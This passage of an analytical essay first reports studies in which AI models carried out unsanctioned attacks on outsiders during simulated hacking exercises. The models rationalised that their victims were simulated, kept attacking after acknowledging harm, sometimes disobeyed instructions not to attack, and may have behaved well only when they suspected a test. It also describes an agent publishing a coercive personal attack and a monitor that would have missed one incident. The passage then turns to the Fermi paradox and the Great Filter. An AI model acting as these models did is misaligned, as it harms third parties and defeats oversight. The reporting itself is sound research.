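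With about four additions, the model said more than half the time, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it did not attack any less often, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly worked far better than the information that the victim was real.

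Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and observed no equally bad argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability can't explain them.

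Other models did the same, but less often. Six of the seven models in the replay attacked in at least some runs in which they would have said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which seemed more aware that it might be in a test.

### Which explanation fits?

A malicious model would do harm even when this didn't help with its task, and neither investigation found that. In the AISI simulations, models attacked outsiders to complete the exercise. The case that most resembles human spite happened outside any test, when an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. Anthropic (2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind, which would make the attack another means to an end. The model could also have learned from the internet to act like an offended programmer.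 Nobody has rerun the case under altered conditions, so it can't settle whether the agent acted out of malice.

A sincere belief that nothing was real explains part of the evidence. The research model stopped when it discovered its mistake, and Mythos 5 stopped when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence. But Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, and in the AISI replay Mythos 5 attacked just as often after being told that its victim was real. The replay was a simulation, so Mythos 5 would have been right to doubt what the summary said about the maintainer. But that doubt would not explain why it said, when asked, that the attack would hurt someone.

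Even a sincere belief that the target was simulated would be a poor excuse for attacking it. Suppose finishing the task is worth B, attacking a real person does harm H, and the target is real with probability p. Attacking is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × H, so p must be below B/H. If the harm is 100 times as great as the benefit, a careful agent would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the target was simulated. In the AISI replay, models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, so most of them were evidently not making this calculation.

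The behaviour may be an artefact of the test conditions, which AISI's *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and without the usual safeguards attacked real targets. In a hacking test, a model is also told to break into something, which is why Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

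But the conditions can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same ones. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to one:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60 per cent |
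| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. The other models more often treated the online services as real.

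Recklessness fits the findings best. A reckless model would harm outsiders, whether or not they are real, when this helped it finish a task, and would leave them alone once harming them was no longer useful. An instrumental reason to cause harm, of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described, is enough to produce this pattern. On this reading, the models' poor arguments look like excuses for carrying on. But almost all the evidence comes from hacking exercises, and much of it depends on the models' accounts of their own reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behavior.

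Recklessness, like malice, can be a destructive tendency. The incidents so far were small, but a more powerful system with the same disregard for outsiders could do far more damage. It is uncertain whether this tendency comes from humans. People also find convenient reasons for what they already want to do, so models may have learned the habit from human writing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect instead that the cause is training that rewards models for completing tasks, but they admit that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but such examples did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against that explanation. The company could not identify a single cause.

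The simulations are also relevant to the amplification claim. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. More capable versions could overcome such obstacles without being any more willing to do harm. This may be why the rate among OpenAI's models rose from zero in GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent in GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and describes the tests in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

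Anthropic's later models, by contrast, attacked less often. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, and they may have behaved well only for that reason. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it must have suspected a test in 99.5 per cent of runs. That is a high share, but models do not write down every suspicion. In Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

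Such behaviour is harder to restrain when a model can justify it persuasively. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably when tested, but none was running during the incidents. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the various companies' and AISI's failures had this lack of monitoring in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

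## Does the silence of the sky show that civilisations destroy themselves?

The universality claim is that nearly every technological civilisation destroys itself. Wars, drug trials and tests of language models provide evidence only about humans and their machines, and astronomers have never found another civilisation to study. Some writers treat this absence as evidence for the claim, reasoning that if civilisations ought to be common and we can see none, perhaps they do not last.

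### The Fermi paradox

The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who visited the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950. According to Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, a colleague walking to lunch with him mentioned a cartoon of aliens stealing public dustbins in New York. During the meal, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was.

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that alien civilisations are common and the lack of any sign of them. The galaxy's age makes this lack hard to explain. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that a civilisation could send probes throughout the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years if they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so other civilisations have had time to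 cross it thousands of times.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two observations that people often confuse. No aliens have settled here, and astronomers have detected no technology anywhere else, which is called the "Great Silence". The silence is weaker evidence, and most people who search for signals don't find it puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. If a civilisation gave off only as much radio noise as ours, we couldn't detect it from more than about 60 light years away, and the galaxy is 100,000 light years across. Astronomers can say more about gigantic projects. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

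The usual way to estimate how many civilisations we should expect is the Drake equation, which the American astronomer Frank Drake introduced in 1961:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now. R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the average number of years for which they remain detectable.

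The terms before L give the number of new civilisations per year. The equation multiplies that number by L, just as the number of students at a university equals the number who enrol each year times the number of years they stay.

Sebastian von Hoerner in 1961, and Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan in 1966, concluded that the precision of the Drake equation's answer depended mainly on L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, because nobody knew its value to within several powers of ten. The nuclear arms race was an obvious reason to think L might be small. Sagan also thought life began easily, writing that "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops". Anyone who thinks civilisations arise often but sees no sign of them will suspect that they don't last long. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, opens with a question that an astronomer wants to ask aliens in the film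 of Sagan's novel *Contact*, which is how they survived their technological adolescence.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson put the problem in a more general form. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe:

1. The right star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
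5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Our present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

There are about a billion trillion stars in our part of the universe, yet apparently nothing there has completed every step on the list. Hanson infers that at least one step must be extremely improbable, and calls this obstacle the Great Filter. It might lie behind us, for instance at the origin of life, or ahead of us, between our present stage and the last one. The easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining one must be, so Hanson concludes that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news, though valuable.

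The argument assumes that some civilisations would want to spread. Hanson argues that only a few members of a species need to try. When imperial China gave up exploration for a time, competitors in Europe explored instead. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, instead explains the absence of aliens by arguing that exponential growth can't be sustained. Civilisations that tried it would collapse, and those that lasted would grow slowly or not at all. If so, the sky could look empty even if there were many old, peaceful civilisations.

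In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) calls it a "disconcerting hypothesis" that the filter is a destructive tendency common to almost all advanced civilisations. He argues that the filter would have to be an existential catastrophe that strikes almost all of them. A collapse like that of the Roman or Mayan civilisation, which might delay colonisation by a thousand years, would not explain the silence. Some planets are billions of years older than ours, so a species there could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached us long ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky and escape them.

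Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover, and whose discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster. Such a technology would be a black ball in his urn metaphor.

A single civilisation that survived and spread could fill the galaxy with its probes or descendants. Suppose a million civilisations reached our stage before we did. If 99 per cent of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. For there to be even a 50 per cent chance that none of the million spread, each one's chance of surviving and spreading would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. If only a hundred civilisations had ever reached our stage, a chance of 1 in 145 would be low enough. So an empty galaxy supports the universality claim only if there have been many civilisations like ours.

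It is hard to think of a human vice that would destroy nearly every civilisation. Premise 1 of the argument from human nature requires only that destructive dispositions be widespread among people. A filter would require those dispositions, or something equally deadly, in nearly every species that built a radio telescope, including any much more cautious or less quarrelsome than we are.

### A lifetime of 200 years

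In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposes AI as the technology that meets Bostrom's conditions. He argues that AI improves much faster than space travel because AI depends mostly on computation, whereas settling another planet means overcoming limits on energy, materials and the human body. A civilisation will therefore build superintelligent AI while all its members still live on one planet, where a single disaster can kill them all. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers used too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

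Garrett estimates that this happens within 100 to 200 years of a civilisation's becoming detectable, and puts that figure into the Drake equation. The first three terms multiply to about 0.1. For the three biological and social terms, Garrett adopts another 0.1, which many astronomers would accept. The equation becomes

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L,

so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations in the whole galaxy. It would not be surprising if radio astronomers had missed them.

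The result depends heavily on the second 0.1, and Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If those three terms multiply to 10⁻¹⁰, then N = 10⁻¹¹ × L, and civilisations could last almost any length of time without our noticing them.

| Average lifetime | N if the biological terms multiply to 0.1 | N if they multiply to 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 0.000000002 |
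| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1 billion years | 10 million | 0.01 |

In the last column, the chance that the galaxy contains another civilisation at any given moment is only about one in a hundred, even if civilisations last a billion years. The sky could therefore be silent without civilisations being short-lived.

The optimistic figure is also a problem for Garrett's own proposal. It implies one new civilisation every century, or 10 million over the past billion years. An average lifetime of 200 years would explain why few are broadcasting now, but not why none of the 10 million ever sent out probes, unless each had less than about a 1 in 14 million chance of doing so. Garrett's reasons for expecting AI to be dangerous are similar to those people give for Earth, and few people who fear AI think our own chance of survival is that low.

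Garrett gets the lifetime from a guess about technology and then checks it against the silence, while Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) start from the silence. In *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy*, they calculate that if intelligent life is common, civilisations can last no more than about 5,000 years under their most optimistic assumptions about its origin. They stress that this is an upper limit derived from the Fermi paradox and not a prediction. Nikos Prantzos had already shown why the limit depends on intelligent life being common. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) plots how often civilisations arise against how long they last. The paradox appears in only one region of the chart, and civilisations can fall outside it by being either too rare or too short-lived.

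### Weapons in many hands

John Sotos gives a more definite mechanism for short lives. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the many-hands formula over time. If E people or groups are able to end a civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that the civilisation survives y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y).

The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P), and the average lifetime must be less than 1/(E × P).

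To estimate E for Earth, Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 author names appeared on five or more of these papers. If each of those people had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 39 years, or about 390 years if the chance were 1 in 100 million. Both figures are hypothetical, because genetic techniques have not yet given such people the power to end civilisation.

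Sotos argues that nearly every civilisation would face this danger. Any evolved creatures would suffer from inherited diseases and want to cure them, and the knowledge needed to repair genes can also be used to attack them. Medicine would probably also come before interstellar travel, so the whole population would still be on one crowded planet when the danger arose.

The model produces a severe filter quickly. Half of the remaining civilisations die in each median survival time, so after 80 such periods only about one in 10²⁴ is left. With a median of 100 years, that takes 8,000 years.

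But this assumes that every civilisation has the same E and P. Suppose one in a thousand found a reliable defence, or restricted the technology so strictly that E stayed at zero. Those civilisations would survive indefinitely, so the proportion surviving would never fall to one in 10²⁴. Of a million civilisations, a thousand would still be there to colonise the galaxy. Sotos allows that defences can lower E, but replies that defensive technology usually lags behind. That may be true of most civilisations, but the filter works only if it is true of nearly all of them.

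Sotos also counts a civilisation as finished when it can no longer communicate across space. An engineered plague might end that ability but leave survivors who rebuilt in a few thousand years. By Bostrom's standard, such a plague would be only a delay. The model is more persuasive as a warning to a species with widespread biotechnology than as an explanation of an empty galaxy.

### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

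All these proposals assume that civilisations should be common. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that nobody should be very confident of this. People usually put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, and multiplying these guesses hides how uncertain they are.

They illustrate the mistake with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all of them gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilisations very rare.

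The real uncertainties are much larger. Nobody has observed life beginning, and the rate at which it does could depend on a chance arrangement of molecules whose probability falls exponentially with their size. Sandberg and colleagues treat this rate as uncertain by about 200 orders of magnitude, and they give L a range from 100 years to 10 billion years. When they combine the ranges for all the terms, the average value of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The average is so high because N is very large in a small share of the possible cases. Before taking the silence into account, they find a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

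They then update these figures to account for the silence, which raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the kind of silence considered. Failing to hear radio signals from nearby stars makes little difference, but the absence of interstellar settlement makes a large one. The estimate of how often life begins changes most, with its median falling by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for L falls by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence gives "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

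This is because evidence most changes the estimates we were least sure of. Our estimate of how often life begins has by far the most room to be too high, so the silence of the sky mainly lowers that estimate and barely changes our estimate of how often civilisations destroy themselves.

The choice of 200 orders of magnitude is arbitrary, but the conclusion would hold with far less uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues report that it changes only if the uncertainty about the past steps falls below about seven orders of magnitude, or if we become radically unsure whether intelligent species become detectable. Biologists would have to learn a great deal about the origin of life to reduce the uncertainty that far.

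### Early filter or late filter?

Bayes' rule shows what silence can establish without any particular estimate for the Drake equation. The probability of a hypothesis H after we observe silence is

P(H | silence) = P(silence | H) × P(H) / P(silence).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no filter, a 40 per cent chance of a filter in our past and a 10 per cent chance of one in our future. Suppose also, to keep the sum simple, that the galaxy would certainly be full without a filter and would certainly look empty with either kind.

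| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Early filter | 40 per cent | 100 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Late filter | 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 20 per cent |

The early and late filters predict silence equally well, so silence alone doesn't favour one over the other. The early filter was four times as likely as the late one before the observation, and it still is afterwards.

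The silence doubled this person's probability of a late filter, so Hanson's warning has some force. But the increase came entirely from the 50 per cent they had given to a crowded galaxy. Someone who had given that possibility only 5 per cent, and divided the rest in the same proportions, would raise the probability of a late filter from 19 to 20 per cent. The silence therefore gives most reason for alarm to people who, like Sagan, were confident that the galaxy was crowded.

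Other evidence could help distinguish an early filter from a late one. Ruins of a civilisation, or a signal from one that later fell silent, would favour a late filter. If biochemists got life to begin easily in a laboratory, that would also favour a late filter, because it would make an early one less plausible. Studies of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI bear on the question more directly, because they concern the step humanity has yet to take.

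Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, tries to rule out an early filter using the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is typical of planets like it. If so, life begins easily on such planets, and the filter is more likely to be something civilisations do to themselves. Bailey regards AI as a stronger candidate than nuclear weapons, which are hard to make and which we have so far survived. But Earth is not a random sample of planets. Bostrom points out that every observer will come from a planet where intelligent life arose, whether life is common or rare, so finding ourselves on one is no evidence that most planets are like it.

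### Counting observers

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, reaches a more alarming conclusion from the fact that we exist. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule that makes the probability of a possible world proportional to the number of people in it who, for all you know, could be you.

An analogy with a prize draw gives the rule some appeal. If a coin toss decided whether a draw had one winner or a thousand, and you won, you should strongly suspect that there were a thousand. Supporters of SIA think finding yourself alive is similar to finding that you have won.

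Suppose that with an early filter only one civilisation in our part of the universe ever reaches our stage, while with a late filter a million do. Even if we began 99.9 per cent sure that the filter was early, the weights would be

0.999 × 1 for the early filter and 0.001 × 1,000,000 for the late one.

The late filter would now be about 99.9 per cent likely, because it leaves far more people in our position. Almost all of their civilisations would be about to fail. Grace published the argument in March 2010 as *SIA doomsday*.

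In a thesis later that year, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace compared this rule with two others. Full non-indexical conditioning favours worlds in which someone is likely to have exactly your experiences, and usually gives similar results to SIA. The self-sampling assumption, or SSA, treats you as a random member of some class of observers, so it favours worlds in which people at our stage make up a larger share of that class. Its results therefore depend on who belongs to the class. Grace found that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, and that SSA often does. At most one of the three rules can be correct, but *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* argues that we need not decide which, as long as one of them is roughly right.

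That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the two rules reach similar conclusions for incompatible reasons. SSA can lead to pessimism through the doomsday argument, which Bailey illustrates by supposing that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. If humanity ends after 100 billion people, the chance of having exactly your place in the order is 1 in 100 billion. If it spreads through space and reaches 10¹⁸ people, the chance is 1 in 10¹⁸. Starting from even odds, the probability of expansion falls to about 1 in 10 million. (Bailey gets about 1 in 1,000, but uses 10¹⁴ people in the calculation.) SIA cancels this argument completely. The larger population makes your exact place 10 million times less likely, but SIA also makes the larger population 10 million times more likely.

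Many philosophers reject SIA because it lets us settle scientific questions without evidence. Bostrom imagines physicists who are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Grace's argument works the same way, since it could outweigh almost any biological evidence that life is rare. A defender can answer that rejecting SIA also has strange consequences, such as the doomsday argument.

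Even people who accept SIA disagree about what follows. *SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If the galaxy were too young for anyone to have crossed it, it would be silent with or without a filter. Also, if a civilisation that spread through space ran enormous numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA would favour that world even more strongly, because it would contain more people who could be us. We would then probably be living in a simulation run by someone who had got past the filter.

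*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* finds that, under SIA, we should be almost certain of meeting other civilisations if we ever leave our galaxy. On average, they would have settled 95 per cent of the universe we can reach by the time we got there. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations, so it tends to favour worlds in which some of them succeed, provided they are too far away for us to have noticed. It therefore gives much more support to the idea that most civilisations fail than to the idea that none survives.

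### Hard steps and life on Mars

The best-known argument for an early filter comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of the Sun have no obvious connection, so we have no reason to expect them to take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter inferred that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On the rare planets where it evolves in time, it will tend to take up much of the star's lifetime.

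Under this model, the most difficult steps should be roughly evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty. Hanson explains why with the example of a burglar who has an hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the very rare cases where he opens all five in time, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, because much longer times would not fit within the hour.

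The history of life somewhat fits this pattern. Writers often name five hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average about 840 million years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Each step also seems to have happened just once.

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for them late. Animals need oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere took billions of years to accumulate enough of it.

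They also offer several explanations for why a step might seem unique. The first species to make a change may fill the available space and keep out rivals. It may also destroy the conditions that allowed the change, as oxygen-producing microbes did when they transformed the atmosphere in which life had begun. Or other lineages may have taken the same step and vanished without trace. For example, complex cells seem to have captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent organs at least twice. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, more than a billion years ago, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* seems to have done it independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

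Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. If they are right, though, one reason for believing that the filter is behind us becomes much weaker. They think the Great Filter then no longer has a basis, but that follows only if the emptiness of the galaxy needs no explanation, perhaps because we have hardly looked. If it does need one, the explanation must lie elsewhere, possibly in our future. Their argument also covers only some early filters. It adds little information about how often life begins, the question on which Sandberg and colleagues find most of the uncertainty.

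Mars could provide some evidence. In September 2025, scientists working on NASA's Perseverance rover reported a possible sign of ancient life in a mudstone from Jezero Crater. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots of iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. Chemical reactions without life can also produce these minerals, and the scientists could not rule that out. The rover collected a sample that might settle the question, but it is still on Mars.

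Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would prove lifeless. If life had begun twice in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the filter. We can estimate the effect on our prospects by dividing the 80 per cent probability of an early filter into 50 per cent for the origin of life and 30 per cent for later biological steps. Proof that life began separately on Mars would rule out the origin of life, raising the probability of the later steps from 30 to 60 per cent and that of a late filter from 20 to 40 per cent. Fossils of complex animals would be much worse news, because they would rule out most of the later steps as well.

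Microbes would have this effect only if they had arisen independently of life on Earth. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth, and might have carried living cells too. If we turned out to be related to Martian life, we would still know of life beginning only once.

### Could AI be the filter?

If AI destroyed the species that built it, the AI would still exist. If it then spread through the galaxy, we should see signs of it, or it should have reached us. So even if AI killed every species that built it, that might not explain why the sky is empty.

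Garrett notices the problem and writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to space, so its absence is evidence for a filter that stops progress within a few centuries. For this to work, the disaster must usually destroy the machines too. A nuclear war started by AI weapons might do that, since early AI would still depend on factories and power stations that people maintained. Garrett's other scenario, in which a superintelligent AI deliberately removes its makers, is a much weaker explanation. An AI capable of that could probably keep itself running, and nothing in the scenario would then stop it from spreading.

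*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations in which AI came to dominate the Milky Way in most cases and the wider universe in virtually all, because it could travel far faster than its biological makers. The paper suggests that such an AI would see us as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore us or study us. This would explain the silence of the sky only if all the machines in the galaxy left the stars and planets looking untouched.

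The economist Sergey Ivliev also thinks AI makes the paradox worse. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) considers a civilisation whose machines can mine, manufacture and repair themselves away from their home planet. Sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station generates in half a day. Such probes could carry archives and genetic material as a backup against disaster at home. Since they need so little energy, any civilisation that reasonably valued its own survival would want some, and one civilisation could fill its region within about 10 million years. Ivliev concludes that old and stable civilisations probably never reached this stage anywhere near us, so the filter lies before this stage.

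Ivliev expects the probes to be small, quiet and rarely active. Such probes would be hard to notice, so our failure to notice any is weak evidence that none exist. He accepts that searches for alien objects in the solar system are underdeveloped, and that a small, inactive one would be very hard to find. His argument will be stronger if thorough searches of the Moon and the asteroids find nothing.

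The astrophysicist Sergey Popov offers an explanation for the silence that does not require civilisations to destroy themselves. He suggests that as civilisations become too complicated for their members to manage, they hand over large decisions to AI. According to Tomaswick's summary in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026), Popov argues that a rational AI would have no interest in conquest, romance or prestige, and so would see no point in a galactic empire. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, quoted in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, make the related suggestion that posthuman minds need not be "aggressive or expansionist at all", because natural selection will not shape them.

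Zador and LeCun gave a similar reply to fears of domineering machines. Ivliev objects that an AI without such ambitions might still want a backup, because what is rational depends on one's goals. Explaining the silence this way would also require all AI systems in every civilisation, not just most of them, to stay at home for millions of years.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, attributes the silence of the sky to falling birth rates. If women worldwide eventually had an average of 1.35 children, Dougan calculates, the human population would drop to about 10 million in the mid-2500s and 10,000 around the year 3000. Other intelligent species would also learn to prevent infant deaths and control reproduction, and might dwindle in the same way. This account involves no violence or recklessness, so it describes destruction by neglect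 at most. The decline would also have to occur in every group within every species, because a community of 10,000 people that grew by 1 per cent a year would have more than 200 million members after a thousand years.

Dougan then asks why the machines of vanished species have not colonised the galaxy, and answers that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop when nobody needs them. This inference is weak for two reasons. A self-copying probe could keep copying itself without being conscious, as bacteria do. The machines may also be missing because no other civilisation ever existed to build them.

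| Proposal | What prevents visible expansion | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett | Disaster strikes before a civilisation settles other planets | It usually perishes with its makers |
| Ivliev | Civilisations rarely reach self-sustaining space industry | It would spread quietly if it got that far |
| Popov | AI sees no reason for an empire | It survives and stays at home |
| Dougan | Populations shrink to nothing | It stops when its users are gone |

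Only Garrett's proposal makes AI a destroyer that also fails to spread, and these two features are hard to reconcile. The usual reason to fear superintelligent AI is instrumental convergence, which means that an agent would seek resources and safety because they help it achieve its goals. Such an agent would have the same reasons to leave its planet, so the more closely an AI matches the one people fear, the less well it explains the silence.

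That does not make such an AI less likely on Earth. If civilisations are extremely rare, there would be no alien AI for us to see, however dangerous AI was. We also could not expect to have seen one arrive, because an AI that expanded at close to the speed of light would give almost no warning and might use up a planet before anyone evolved there. Species like ours would then exist only in regions that no such AI had yet reached, and would see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues published a similar model of "grabby" aliens in 2021, in which civilisations like ours appear before an expanding frontier reaches them.

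According to a comment on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's argument for a late filter raises the probability only of catastrophes that leave the galaxy empty. Engineered plagues and nuclear wars could do that, but an AI that killed us and then spread would not, so the argument makes such an AI a smaller concern relative to the others.
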